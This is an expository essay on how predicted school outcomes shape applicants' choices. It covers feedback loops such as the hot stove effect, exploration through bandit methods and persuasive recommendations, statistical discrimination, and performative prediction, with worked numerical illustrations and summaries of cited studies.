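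Before using the tool, the twelve students in the first study said they chose courses by workload, by balancing hard courses with easy ones, or by following the order of the degree. Afterwards, all twelve named predicted performance as the most important factor. Each student had tried out several sets of courses, and when these were ranked by the upper end of the predicted grade average, the final choice was on average at the 96th percentile. In recordings, students often disregarded workload and difficulty.

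A larger follow-up didn't confirm the θ close to 1 that this result suggests. It analysed 79 students, who made one selection without predictions and four with them. Some saw specific displays, such as a number or a range, and others saw vague ones, such as colours or faces. With the specific displays, the average predicted grade of the chosen courses rose from 7.33 out of 10 to between 7.61 and 7.72. With the vague displays, it didn't change significantly. Students' final choices were also far from the best grades available, ranking at about the 59th percentile of the sets they had tried, measured by the highest grade in each set. This figure was highest, at 66, when they saw no predictions.

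One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the follow-up hid the predicted overall grade average, which matters a great deal to these students because employers ask for it. The predictions for single courses may have influenced them less. Students also always made the selection without predictions first, so practice could explain some of the rise. However, the students with vague displays had the same practice and showed no significant change.

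Students who saw an exact number also chose lighter courses, averaging 3.84 hours a week each instead of 4.34. Yet 76% of these students found a range more believable than an exact grade, and several said that a margin of error made them trust the prediction more. In 49% of the selection tasks, students did not open the explanation of where the numbers came from.

Both studies probably overstate how much students trust predictions. For ethical reasons, the students chose for a fictional student, from courses that their own programme didn't offer. They had no gossip about the lecturers and no friends who had taken the course, so they had little to weigh against the prediction. Normally, 83% of students at this university ask other students about courses.

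### Recommendations that arrive after the decision

In real admissions, families often decide before they see any recommendation. *The Promise and Limits of Digital Nudges* (Elacqua, Kutscher and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on the school admission platform of Recife, Brazil, during the 2023 enrolment process, and analysed 8,631 primary school applicants. When a family in one group clicked on a school, the platform displayed nearby schools from the top 40% of a state quality index. A second group saw the nearest schools regardless of quality, and a control group saw no recommendations. The platform tailored the list to each child's address and grade, but the index rated whole schools and did not predict how an individual child would perform.

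In 76% of cases in the quality group, the first recommended school had a higher rating than the one the family had clicked on. Yet only 14% of applicants in that group listed any recommended school, compared with 24% in the distance group. On average, neither kind of recommendation significantly changed the quality of the schools that families listed. Top-rated schools made up 46.9% of the average list in the quality group and 45.8% in the control group.

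Even the 14% and 24% overstate the influence of the recommendations, since some of these families would have listed the same schools anyway. Families who took a recommendation listed about 2.5 schools on average, compared with 1.4 for all applicants. But the recommendations hardly changed the average list length in each group as a whole, which suggests that the families who took them were mostly going to list several schools anyway. In the quality group, families who took the advice listed better schools than the control group did, but they chose whether to take it, so we can't credit the advice with all of the difference.

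Timing explains much of this. About 30% of parents answered a survey after applying, and 75.6% of them said they had settled on a specific school before logging in. Families spent about three minutes on the site, 99% logged in only once, and nearly three-quarters listed a single school. Until 2022, Recife had assigned places on a first-come, first-served basis, and many parents evidently still hurried. They may have trusted the ratings but seen them only after choosing a school. The design also played a part. An earlier experiment in the same city had changed choices by listing all schools in order of quality, which parents could hardly overlook, whereas the recommendations appeared in a panel that they could ignore.

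In the two-school market with α = 0.8, a generous θ of 14% gives the applicant who needs help a 47.9% chance of ending up at the school with the worse record, slightly below the 50% chance under random choice.

### Warnings about the chance of a place

Applicants respond more when a prediction tells them that their current plan is likely to fail. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) studied warnings in Chile's national admission system. The platform used earlier years' data and the applications already submitted to estimate each applicant's risk of getting no place, and it warned anyone whose risk was 30% or more. The researchers isolated the warning's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below this cutoff.

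The warning led 21.6% of applicants to add schools to their lists. Those who added schools lowered their risk by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%, and enrolled in schools whose value added was 0.10 standard deviations higher. A similar system in New Haven, Connecticut, sent its warnings by email, and 13.8% of applicants near the cutoff lengthened their lists, which cut their risk by 42%. Messages that encouraged families to add schools without mentioning their risk had no effect in either place.

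The predictions worked because applicants' own beliefs were far off. Those who faced some risk of not getting a place overestimated their chances by 32 percentage points on average, and applicants with almost no chance put it at nearly 70%. Many had stopped looking for schools because they expected to get in. Few had a strong opinion of the alternatives either. In a survey of almost 49,000 applicants, 64% said they knew their first choice well, but only 17% said the same of a randomly chosen school nearby.

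These results don't show that applicants would rerank schools because of predicted performance. Families can respond to a risk warning by adding schools while keeping their favourite at the top of the list, and nearly all of the changes in Chile were additions. To follow a performance prediction, a family may have to accept that its favourite is the wrong choice. Families are probably most likely to follow predictions about schools they hardly know, because they have few observations of their own that could contradict the prediction.

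Schools lower on an applicant's list can still affect the record of results. In Chile, most of the extra placements were at schools with unfilled seats, and each one produces a result at a school the applicant had not originally listed.

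## How a poor early record persists when applicants stay away

If a school gets a low prediction, fewer applicants go there, so there are fewer new results that could show the prediction is wrong. In the tutoring example, a misleading gap grew because better-prepared students kept enrolling at A. A gap can also survive when both schools teach equally well and attract the same kind of student, because too little new evidence comes in.

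Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, mention an extreme case. An Israeli court ordered the government to reveal the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The differences were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly preferred to have the operation abroad. Israeli hospitals almost stopped performing it, so nobody could find out whether their record was due to poor care or bad luck.

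### An illustration with two equally good schools

Suppose, using invented numbers, that schools A and B are both worth 70 points to every applicant. The prediction for A is 70. B's first cohort of 50 students averaged 66, perhaps because the building opened late, so the prediction for B is 66. Applicants' own observations of each school are right on average but typically off by 5 points, and θ is the weight they give the prediction, as in the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues.

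An applicant chooses B only if their own impression favours B strongly enough to outweigh the 4-point gap between the predictions. The probability of this is

Φ(−4θ / (7.07(1 − θ))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 7.07 is the typical error in the difference between two impressions (5 × √2).

Every year 100 new applicants choose a school, and each school has room for all of them. B's new students average exactly 70. If the prediction for B is the average of all its results so far, it is still 4 × 50/(50 + n) points too low after n new students.

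| Trust θ | Choose B in the first year | Years until B is at most 2 points too low | Years until B is at most 1 point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | never | never |

Trust of up to 0.5 delays the recovery by only a year or two, while full trust prevents it. At a trust of 0.8, B gets one student in the first year and only six in the tenth. The recovery then speeds up because each new result narrows the gap, which attracts more applicants.

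Real applicants probably wouldn't all stay away. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, about a fifth of the participants ignored the advice. If a fifth of applicants ignored the prediction and everyone else followed it, half of that fifth would choose B. B would then get 10 students a year, and its predicted performance would be within 1 point of its true value after 15 years.

Limiting the places at A helps B much more. If A has only 60 places, at least 40 applicants end up at B every year, and B's error falls to 1 point or less within four years at every level of trust. Under full trust, B is still everyone's second choice during those years, but its record improves. The record recovers only if the 40 are like the other applicants. If A picks the 60 strongest, B's new results stay low because it gets the weaker applicants, and its record doesn't recover.

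Deleting old results is a less reliable fix. With the simulation's default of three years of data and θ = 0.8, about four students would go to B in the three years after the bad cohort, and the next prediction would depend only on their results. If individual results typically vary by 10 points, the average of four is typically off by 5, so about one time in five it would fall below 66 again. At full trust, no results would be left, and what happens to B would depend on how the software treats an empty record.

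### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

If B's first cohort had been lucky instead and averaged 74, about 99 of the next 100 applicants would choose B at θ = 0.8. Their results would average 70, and B's prediction would go from 4 points too high to 1.3 within a year. A prediction that starts 4 points too low takes 16 years to get that close.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March showed that repeating what worked before biases people against risky or new options. The bias weakens when people adapt more slowly or less precisely, as it does with lower trust in the table, but they then also stay longer with options that really are bad.

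Early work on the effect assumed that people avoid a bad option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the effect also occurs when they merely choose it less often. His example is a firm that prefers graduates of university A but hires some from university B when too few from A accept its offers.

In his simplest model, a learner sees k results, then h more if their average is above the true value and l more if it is below. If the results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the final average is off by

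−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

in expectation. This is negative whenever h is larger than l. With two results at first and then either ten more or one more, the final average is 0.14σ too low in expectation, and it is below the true value 59% of the time. A first average that is 1 point too high ends up only 1/6 of a point too high, because ten new results dilute it. One that is 1 point too low ends up 2/3 of a point too low.

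If individual results vary by 10 points, the bias in this example is 1.4 points. By the same formula, the bias is less than 0.4 points when a first cohort of 50 is followed by 100 students after a good start and none after a bad one. Ordinary luck in a large cohort therefore causes little bias on average, and a 4-point shortfall like B's needs a cause that affected everyone, such as the late building. Luck affects personal predictions more, because even a large school can have few past students who resemble the applicant.

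One remedy is to move estimates based on few results closer to the average of all schools. Denrell shows that a learner who does this perfectly has no bias on average. Even so, 53% of estimates are below the overall average in a version of the example above, and 58% are when results are noisier. The high estimates are based on more results, so they can be further from the average, which balances the larger number of slightly low ones.

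Online ratings follow a similar pattern. In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 80 million ratings and found that items with high averages attract more new ratings. In their simulations, this pushed averages down, especially for items with few ratings, which then ranked lower than they deserved. An experiment and the rating data both fitted this prediction. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) call it a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" because many people share one record, and none of them needs to have had a bad experience personally. Ratings are only a partial guide to school records, since customers choose whether to leave a rating.

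In some settings the asymmetry is reversed. *Social Influence Bias* reports a randomised experiment that manipulated the early scores of some online comments. Users corrected the falsely low scores, while the falsely high ones attracted more praise and ended up 25% higher on average. Readers still saw the low-rated comments and could easily disagree with the score, whereas a school's low prediction can be corrected only if somebody enrols there.

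### A sensible choice that leaves the next cohort uninformed

In the illustration, applicants who avoid B lose nothing, because A is just as good. The only harm is to B, which has unfilled places. But if B were actually worth 73, everyone who went to A would lose 3 points, and under full trust no result would ever reveal this.

Each applicant may still be right to choose A. Suppose everyone knows that A is worth 70 and that B is worth either 60 or 72, with equal probability. B is then worth 66 on average, so an applicant who cares about their own result should choose A.

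Suppose ten students go to B anyway, and their results show what B is worth. They lose 4 points each on average, or 40 in total. Half the time, their results show that B is worth 72, and each of the next year's 100 applicants gains 2 points by going there. Averaged over both outcomes, later applicants gain 100 points in total every year. But the original ten get none of this gain, because they choose only once.

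Kremer and colleagues conclude that a website that always gives the most accurate current recommendation will explore too little in the long run. Better prediction methods alone don't solve this, because the estimate of 66 was already the best available. It stayed the best because everyone acted on it, so no new results came in to revise it.

### Sending some applicants to find out

Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has several machines with unknown payouts and must divide plays between the one that looks best so far (exploitation) and others that might be better (exploration). The simplest solution is to play a random machine a small, fixed share of the time. This wastes plays on machines that are clearly bad, so most methods explore more where uncertainty is greater.

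An upper confidence bound method ranks options by how good they could plausibly be. Suppose the estimate for B is 66 with a typical error of 4, and the estimate for A is 70 with a typical error of 1. If the method adds twice the error to each estimate, B gets 74 and A gets 72. B therefore ranks first until new results reduce its error.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. For each applicant, the software draws one plausible value for A and one for B and recommends the school with the higher draw. With the estimates above, it recommends B to about 17 of 100 applicants. If they all follow the recommendation and average 70, and individual results vary by 10 points, B's estimate rises to about 69, and the software recommends B to about 31 applicants the next year. If every applicant had instead followed a ranking by the best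 estimate alone, nobody would have gone to B.

But applicants make their own choices. On current evidence, a recommendation for B is bad advice for the applicant who receives it, and applicants who know this will ignore it.

Kremer and colleagues work out how much exploration a planner can achieve by persuasion. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each with a fixed but unknown payoff. Only the planner sees earlier payoffs, but everyone knows how the planner chooses recommendations.

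In their example, the payoff of option 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, and that of option 2 anywhere between −5 and 5. The first person chooses option 1, which has the higher average. If the planner publishes the payoff, the second person tries option 2 only if option 1 paid less than 0, which happens one time in six, and otherwise nobody ever tries option 2.

Suppose the planner instead keeps the payoff secret and recommends option 2 whenever option 1 paid 1 or less. A second person who gets that recommendation can infer only that option 1 paid between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. Option 2 also pays 0 on average, so they have no reason to refuse. The chance that the second person explores doubles to one in three.

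Later recommendations for option 2 are more persuasive because they may mean that somebody has already tried it and found it better. The planner can therefore get later people to explore even when option 1 had quite good results. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who have to explore stays below a fixed limit, however many come afterwards. As the market grows, the average loss compared with assigning people to options approaches zero.

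People are also easier to persuade if they don't know their place in the queue, since they can't tell whether they are the ones testing the option. Applicants know only part of this, because they know which year they are applying in but not whether others have already tried a school. No policy can persuade people to try option 2 if they are all certain that option 1 will give a better result than option 2 does on average.

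Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a similar problem for new products. The best policy in their model recommends the product to some users more favourably than the evidence justifies, which they call "spamming". It spams very little right after release, when users would doubt that anyone has tried the product yet, then spams more often, and stops once the product looks bad enough.

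Both methods work only if the recommender knows more than the applicant. Many schools' results are public, and a family that can look up B's average of 66 won't believe a recommendation that implies something better. Persuasion is more realistic for personal predictions, because applicants usually can't see the underlying data.

An agency that assigns the places itself doesn't need to persuade anyone. Kasy and Teytelboym (2022), in *Matching with semi-bandits*, adapt Thompson sampling to this case and test it on data from HIAS, an agency that resettles refugees in the United States. The data cover 2,441 families without US ties and 17 local offices. The algorithm estimates 136 employment probabilities, one for each of eight refugee types at each office. Each quarter, it draws a plausible value for every probability, finds the assignment that would be best under those values within every office's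 capacity, and is then updated with data on who found work within 90 days.

In the simulations, this raised employment by two to three percentage points from about 40%, roughly half the gain that perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have achieved. The gains started in the first year. The test somewhat favoured the algorithm, because the simulated outcomes came from the same kind of statistical model that it used to learn. The simulation also kept the probabilities constant, although the real ones changed. Schools would learn more slowly, since exam results can take years to arrive while new cohorts keep choosing on the old record.

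Capacity rules can cause unplanned exploration, as A's 60 places did. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) describes a method that spreads arrivals evenly over time at each location to balance the workload. It also sends similar refugees to a wider range of locations than a method that only maximises predicted employment. But deliberate exploration has a greater downside when places are scarce, because using a place for learning denies it to someone else. *Matching while learning* proposes that a job platform estimate how valuable each scarce type of job is and take that into account when deciding what is worth learning.

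### Who pays for the evidence

The main objection to exploration is that it makes some applicants worse off to help others. Kremer and colleagues speak of "sacrifices" when they discuss the navigation app Waze, whose president admitted that it sometimes recommends a route because nobody has reported on it yet. A driver who loses five minutes today may make up the time tomorrow thanks to someone else's detour, but applicants choose a school only once, so they can't benefit later in the same way.

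In the model by Kremer and colleagues, nobody does worse on average by following the recommendation, given what they know, but the planner controls what they know. Someone who learned that option 1 had paid 0.9 would refuse to swap it for an option that pays 0 on average. A family that later saw the record would probably not be satisfied to hear that the recommendation was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

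Not exploring also harms people. If B is truly worth 73, each student in every later cohort loses 3 points, and B may have to close. B's first students also took a risk without being asked for their consent. It therefore matters who takes the risk and whether they agree to it.

Some ways of exploring are fairly easy to defend. At θ = 0.5, 29 applicants choose B because they like it better. Showing B's prediction as "58 to 74, based on one cohort" instead of "66" would be more honest and would probably attract more such applicants. A district could also compensate students for taking the risk, such as with free transport or extra teaching. Kremer and colleagues find that a planner with a limited budget should spend all of it on persuading the second person, because later people are easier to persuade.

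The algorithm can also be designed to balance precise estimates against the welfare of participants. Caria, Gordon and colleagues did this in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, which used a version of Thompson sampling to test job-search support for refugees in Jordan.

Some groups can lose even when the average outcome improves. In the simulations by Kasy and Teytelboym, working-age men gained substantially, while households whose heads were outside working age and spoke no English did worse than under the actual assignment. This happened mainly because the algorithm maximised total employment, rather than because of exploration. It gave the most useful places to the people whose chances improved most there. A school district that wanted to avoid this would have to set a minimum for each group.

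When popular schools are full, the applicants they turn away already provide evidence about the other schools, so there's little reason to mislead anyone. Deliberate exploration matters more when the favourite can grow almost without limit, as an online degree can. Exploration is hardest to defend when a bad outcome is irreversible. In the transplant case, an expert inspection of the hospitals would have provided better evidence than sending them more patients.

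### Firms that judge familiar groups best

Employers can create the same loop when they choose among applicants. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi model a firm that is better at judging applicants from groups it has recently hired from. Past hires show the firm which qualities matter, and they often help with interviews. An employee who graduated from the same college as an applicant, for example, knows what a good grade there is worth.

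Skill has the same distribution in every group, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus random noise with variance σ². It estimates the skill by dividing what it sees by 1 + σ², and it hires everyone whose estimate is above a threshold τ. The noise in the next round is

σ² = 1/(Pq)^b,

where P is the size of the group, q is the share of it that the firm has just hired, and b determines how quickly noise falls with more hires.

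With the invented values P = 20, b = 1 and τ = 1, a firm that could see skill perfectly would hire 15.9% of the group. If a firm that sees skill imperfectly hired 1.5% last year, the share rises to 1.9%, 2.8% and 4.7% in the next three years and eventually settles at 11.6%. If it hired 1.0% last year, the share falls to 0.7%, then 0.2%, and then practically to zero. The tipping point is about 1.2%, so two equally skilled groups that start with almost the same hiring share can end up with very different ones.

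In this model, the loop can start simply because a group is unfamiliar, without a bad first cohort like School B's. When the signal is noisy, the firm moves every estimate closer to the group's average, so an excellent applicant no longer looks good enough to hire. The same adjustment would help School B, because it would raise the school's estimate from 66 towards the average of all schools.

Scarcity can also either repair a poor record or make it persist. When A has few places, applicants overflow to B and repair its record. But a firm with few jobs can fill them all from the group it knows. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that with few enough jobs, the firm eventually stops hiring from a group that starts behind. Smaller groups are at a disadvantage even if the firm starts by hiring the same share of each group.

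A simulation with a standard machine-learning method gave similar results. The firm judged 5,000 applicants per round on ten characteristics, and with perfect knowledge it would have hired 30% of them. After 100 rounds it was hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25%, depending mainly on how much data it had started with. Baek and Makhdoumi say that when hiring stopped, it was largely because the method pulls estimates towards zero when data are scarce. If a firm can learn enough about one group from its experience with others, the noise never gets high enough to stop hiring.

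In this model, a short, drastic intervention works better than a long, mild one. The firm's judgement depends on recent hires, so a small increase that never gets the group past the tipping point has no lasting effect. One round in which the firm hires the same share from the smaller group as from an established one is always enough, provided a stable positive hiring rate exists for the smaller group. By contrast, old data never lose their value in most bandit models, so the firm would learn as much from 100 hires in one round as from one hire in each of 100 rounds.

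Whether the timing of exploration at school B matters depends on the same assumption. If B's prediction averages all past results, 50 extra students improve it equally whether they come in one year or over ten. If it uses only results from the last three years, five extra students a year never add more than 15 results, while 50 at once make the prediction much more reliable for three years.

Baek and Makhdoumi also consider applicants who can improve their skills through effort. Applicants from a group that the firm regularly hires make that effort. As the firm's judgement of a group gets worse, effort hardly affects which of its members are hired, and they put in less and less. Two groups that started with the same skills then end up with different skills.

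## How predictions change results and retraining settles on them

School B kept its low prediction because too few students enrolled to correct it, but its teaching was as good as School A's throughout. Enrolment can also change how good a school is. Where funding follows students, a popular school gets more money and can hire another maths teacher. Its students may learn from strong classmates, or work harder because others expect it of them. The value added v(y) then depends on who enrols, and therefore on the prediction. A prediction that starts out wrong can become right, and more data then won't change it.

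### Two equal schools that drift apart

In an invented example, schools A and B teach equally well, but A has a predicted lead of d points over B. Applicants' own observations favour neither school on average. The share who choose A is 1/(1 + e^(−θkd)), where θ is applicants' trust in the prediction and k is how sharply their choices follow scores. With k = 0.4, a predicted lead of 2 points brings A 69% of applicants at full trust (θ = 1) and 62% at θ = 0.6.

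Let c be the largest gap in results that enrolment can cause, which happens when everyone goes to the same school. The actual gap is c times the difference between the two schools' shares, and it becomes next year's prediction:

d′ = c · tanh(θkd/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It is almost a straight line near zero, so a small gap changes by a factor of θck/2 each year. With c = 10 and k = 0.4, this factor is 2θ. Gaps therefore die out when θ is below 0.5 and grow when it is above 0.5, until the curve flattens. The table starts with a lead of 2 points that A got by luck.

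| Trust θ | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 5 years | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The size of the first lead affects only the speed of the drift. At θ = 0.6, a lead of 0.1 points takes about 17 years to reach 2 points, and then it too grows to 6.6 points. Basing the prediction on the average of the last three years also slows the drift without changing the threshold.

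The threshold of 0.5 comes from the invented values of c and k. In general it is 2/(ck), so if enrolment can shift results by less than 5 points, gaps die out at every level of trust. Limited places help too. If A can take only 60% of the applicants, the shares differ by at most 0.2 and the gap can't exceed 2 points. (This assumes that only the number of students matters. If A picks the strongest applicants, the gap could be larger.)

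A school can keep a lucky lead even when another school teaches better. Suppose B's teaching is worth 2 points more than A's, which takes 2 points off A's lead every year. At θ = 0.6, A loses an initial lead of 2 points within two years. At full trust, an initial lead of 3 points grows to 6.7 and stays there, although almost all applicants would do better if B ranked above A and got most of the enrolment.

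The formula gives only the gap between A and B, so we can't use it to work out whether applicants as a whole gain or lose. At θ = 0.6, 17% of them end up at B. The average result falls by 1.1 points if the 6.6-point gap arises because B gets worse, but rises by 5.5 points if it arises because A gets better.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt turned this kind of loop into a general theory in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a source that the model doesn't affect. In their framework, each model m produces its own data once people use it. Let R(n, m) be the average error of model n on the data that arise while model m is in use. (The papers write θ for the model, but here θ remains trust.)

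Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the two central definitions:

- A model m is performatively stable if R(m, m) ≤ R(n, m) for every other model n. Anyone who retrains on the data that m produces gets m back.
- A model m is performatively optimal if R(m, m) ≤ R(n, n) for every other model n. This comparison allows for the different data that each model would have produced.

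Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that stability is much easier to check because it requires only data from the model in use. Checking optimality requires knowing how every alternative model would have performed on the data its own use would have produced.

The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges if the data don't respond too strongly. Its measure of the response is the sensitivity ε. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two sets of data is roughly how far the points in one would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other.) The condition also depends on how the error is measured. L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the error can change, and γ is the slowest. If

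εL/γ < 1,

there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it at a geometric rate.

For squared error, L and γ are equal, so the convergence condition is ε < 1. In the two-school illustration, the data respond most strongly near a gap of zero, where ε = 2θ. The condition then becomes θ < 0.5, which is why the critical trust is 0.5.

When the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it can do so at more than one prediction. At θ = 0.6, there are three stable predictions: a lead of 6.6 points for A, a lead of 6.6 for B, and no gap. The no-gap prediction is precarious because the slightest difference between the schools sets off the drift. All three are exactly right once applicants act on them, so they have zero error and are also performatively optimal. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so it gives no reason to prefer two equal schools to one strong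 and one weak one.

Retraining can also alternate between high and low predictions forever. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a high-risk prediction can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A model retrained on these patients may then rate similar patients as low risk, so they don't get the follow-up care and readmissions rise again.

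The 2020 paper gives a simple version of this problem. The prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and the result is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest result produces 0, 1, 0, 1 endlessly, and no single prediction is stable. Sharp cutoffs like this exist in schools. Farina and Perdomo report that in Wisconsin, pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is just below the cutoff for extra help are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

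### What still holds when people respond strongly

Long before machine learning, economists worried that predictions could change the results they were meant to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) begins this history with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast that accounts for its own effect can exist, but they didn't show how to find one.

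Perdomo shows that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however strongly the predictions affect results. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of success do succeed. The proof covers predictions that change people's results but not their recorded characteristics, so it suits a fixed pool of applicants better than the changing group of students at one school.

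Calibration is a weak guarantee. In Perdomo's example, the chance of success is the prediction plus 0.01 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and the prediction minus 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but success and failure are about equally likely, and the expected squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. Predicting 1 would cut the error to 0.01 and produce success 99% of the time, but predicting 0 would give the same error with success 1% of the time. A forecaster who minimises the error therefore has no reason to choose the prediction that makes success more likely.

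Farina and Perdomo let the forecaster randomise, which removes the need for a limit on how strongly people respond. Regret is the forecaster's total error minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret method is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero. They prove that if a forecaster runs such a method for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random for each new prediction, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. The proof is short because regret already compares the models in use with the alternatives on the data those models produced. The remaining difference is chance variation, which averages out.

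In the alternating example, suppose the forecaster predicts the average of all results so far instead of copying the latest one. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, while the results still alternate between 1 and 0. In the long run, no fixed prediction would have had a lower average error on those results. The predictions are stable, but they don't help anyone who wants to know whether the next result will be 1 or 0.

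When the convergence condition fails by a clear margin, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding equilibria in games, a problem that researchers believe has no fast general solution. Randomising between models avoids this difficulty, and the guarantee also covers markets with several forecasters and data that depend on all the models used so far. The last case matters for schools because their money and reputation build up over years. But two identical applicants could see predictions from different models, which would be hard to explain to their families.

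Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a different approach and asks what happens if part of the result doesn't depend on the prediction. For two schools, let v be A's lead in teaching and b the strength of the feedback, so that the actual gap is v + b·d. The forecaster also applies a penalty λ that pulls predictions towards zero. Retraining then gives

d′ = (v + b·d)/(1 + λ),

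which settles at v/(1 + λ − b) as long as b is between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ.

Suppose A's teaching is 2 points better than B's. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, A's predicted lead settles at 4 points, which correctly puts A ahead but is twice the difference in teaching. With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the prediction never settles. If the first prediction wrongly puts B 5 points ahead, B's predicted lead grows to 5.5, then 6.25, and keeps growing. With b still at 1.5 and a penalty of λ = 1, B's predicted lead shrinks from 5 to 2.75 and then to 1.1. A is ahead by the third update, and its predicted lead then approaches 4 points.

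A penalty can make the ranking depend on teaching instead of an early accident. In the first illustration, publishing less than half of the observed gap would have the same effect as lowering trust from full to below 0.5. But the penalty also makes the prediction less accurate. When Hardt's penalised prediction settles at 4, the actual gap is 8. If families learned that the published gaps were too small, they might double them, which would undo the correction.

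The ranking can still be wrong if feedback is stronger at some schools than at others. If two schools' teaching is worth 6 and 5 points more than average, and their feedback strengths are 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, the unpenalised predictions settle at 6/(1 − 0.2) = 7.5 and 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10, so the school with weaker teaching ranks first.

Hardt also shows how to separate teaching from feedback using only three successive predictions. If the predicted gap goes from 0 to 2 to 3, the second change is half the first, so b = 0.5 and the difference in teaching is 2. The method would probably be unreliable with real exam data. If luck raised the third gap from 3 to 4, the same calculation would give b = 1, for which no stable prediction exists.

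### Why good accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

Forecasters normally find mistakes by comparing predictions with results. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that this check fails for self-fulfilling predictions because they produce "errors without error signals".

Their example has three police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots. A software bug that nobody has noticed has made the predictions random. The first captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, where they record more crime, so the predictions seem to come true and the captain comes to trust them more. The second rotates officers through the hotspots to share the hard work, without patrolling them more heavily. After a month, this captain notices that recorded crime is no higher there than elsewhere and complains to the data scientists. The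 third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Recorded crime falls there, and this captain also sees that something is wrong.

The distorted results can go into the data for the next predictions, which King and Mertens call an outcome feedback loop. The apparent success can also make people rely on the predictions more, creating a credibility feedback loop. In the two-school illustration, the two loops can reinforce each other. At θ = 0.45, a predicted lead of 2 points produces an actual lead of 1.8, which looks like a good forecast. If families respond by raising their trust above 0.5, the gap starts to grow instead of shrinking.

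Who measures the result also matters. King and Mertens distinguish a pupil who learns more because a teacher expected success from one who learns the same amount but gets more generous marks. An external exam with a fixed answer key rules out generous marking but not the effect of the teacher's expectations on learning.

A control group that doesn't use the predictions would expose the problem. For schools, the comparison would have to be between whole cities or districts, because applicants who don't see the predictions can still be affected by them. If other families' choices bring school A more money, everyone there benefits, including students who never saw a prediction.

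### An experiment with disclosed scores

A prediction can also affect the person it describes more directly. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this with 566 online participants who played borrowers. An investor could keep 10 units of money, each worth 10 US cents, or hand them over. If the investor handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could repay anything from 0 to 30.

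Borrowers answered a questionnaire. In the main condition, they then learned that a machine-learning model had used their answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, and that the investor had seen the prediction. They decided how much to repay under each possible prediction before learning which one was theirs. In other conditions, the prediction came from a rule based on human experts' judgements, or the investor hadn't seen it. A fifth group played without a prediction and repaid 12.15 units on average.

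| Source of the prediction | Investor saw it? | Repaid after a favourable prediction | Repaid after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Repayments moved towards the algorithm's prediction even when the investor hadn't seen it. Bauer and Gill attribute this to anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their judgement towards it. Borrowers with an unfavourable score also thought investors expected less of them. The drop was largest when the investor had seen the unfavourable score and invested anyway, apparently because borrowers took this as a sign that the investor didn't mind a low repayment. When the warning came from human experts, borrowers seem to have seen the same decision as an act of trust that deserved a reward.

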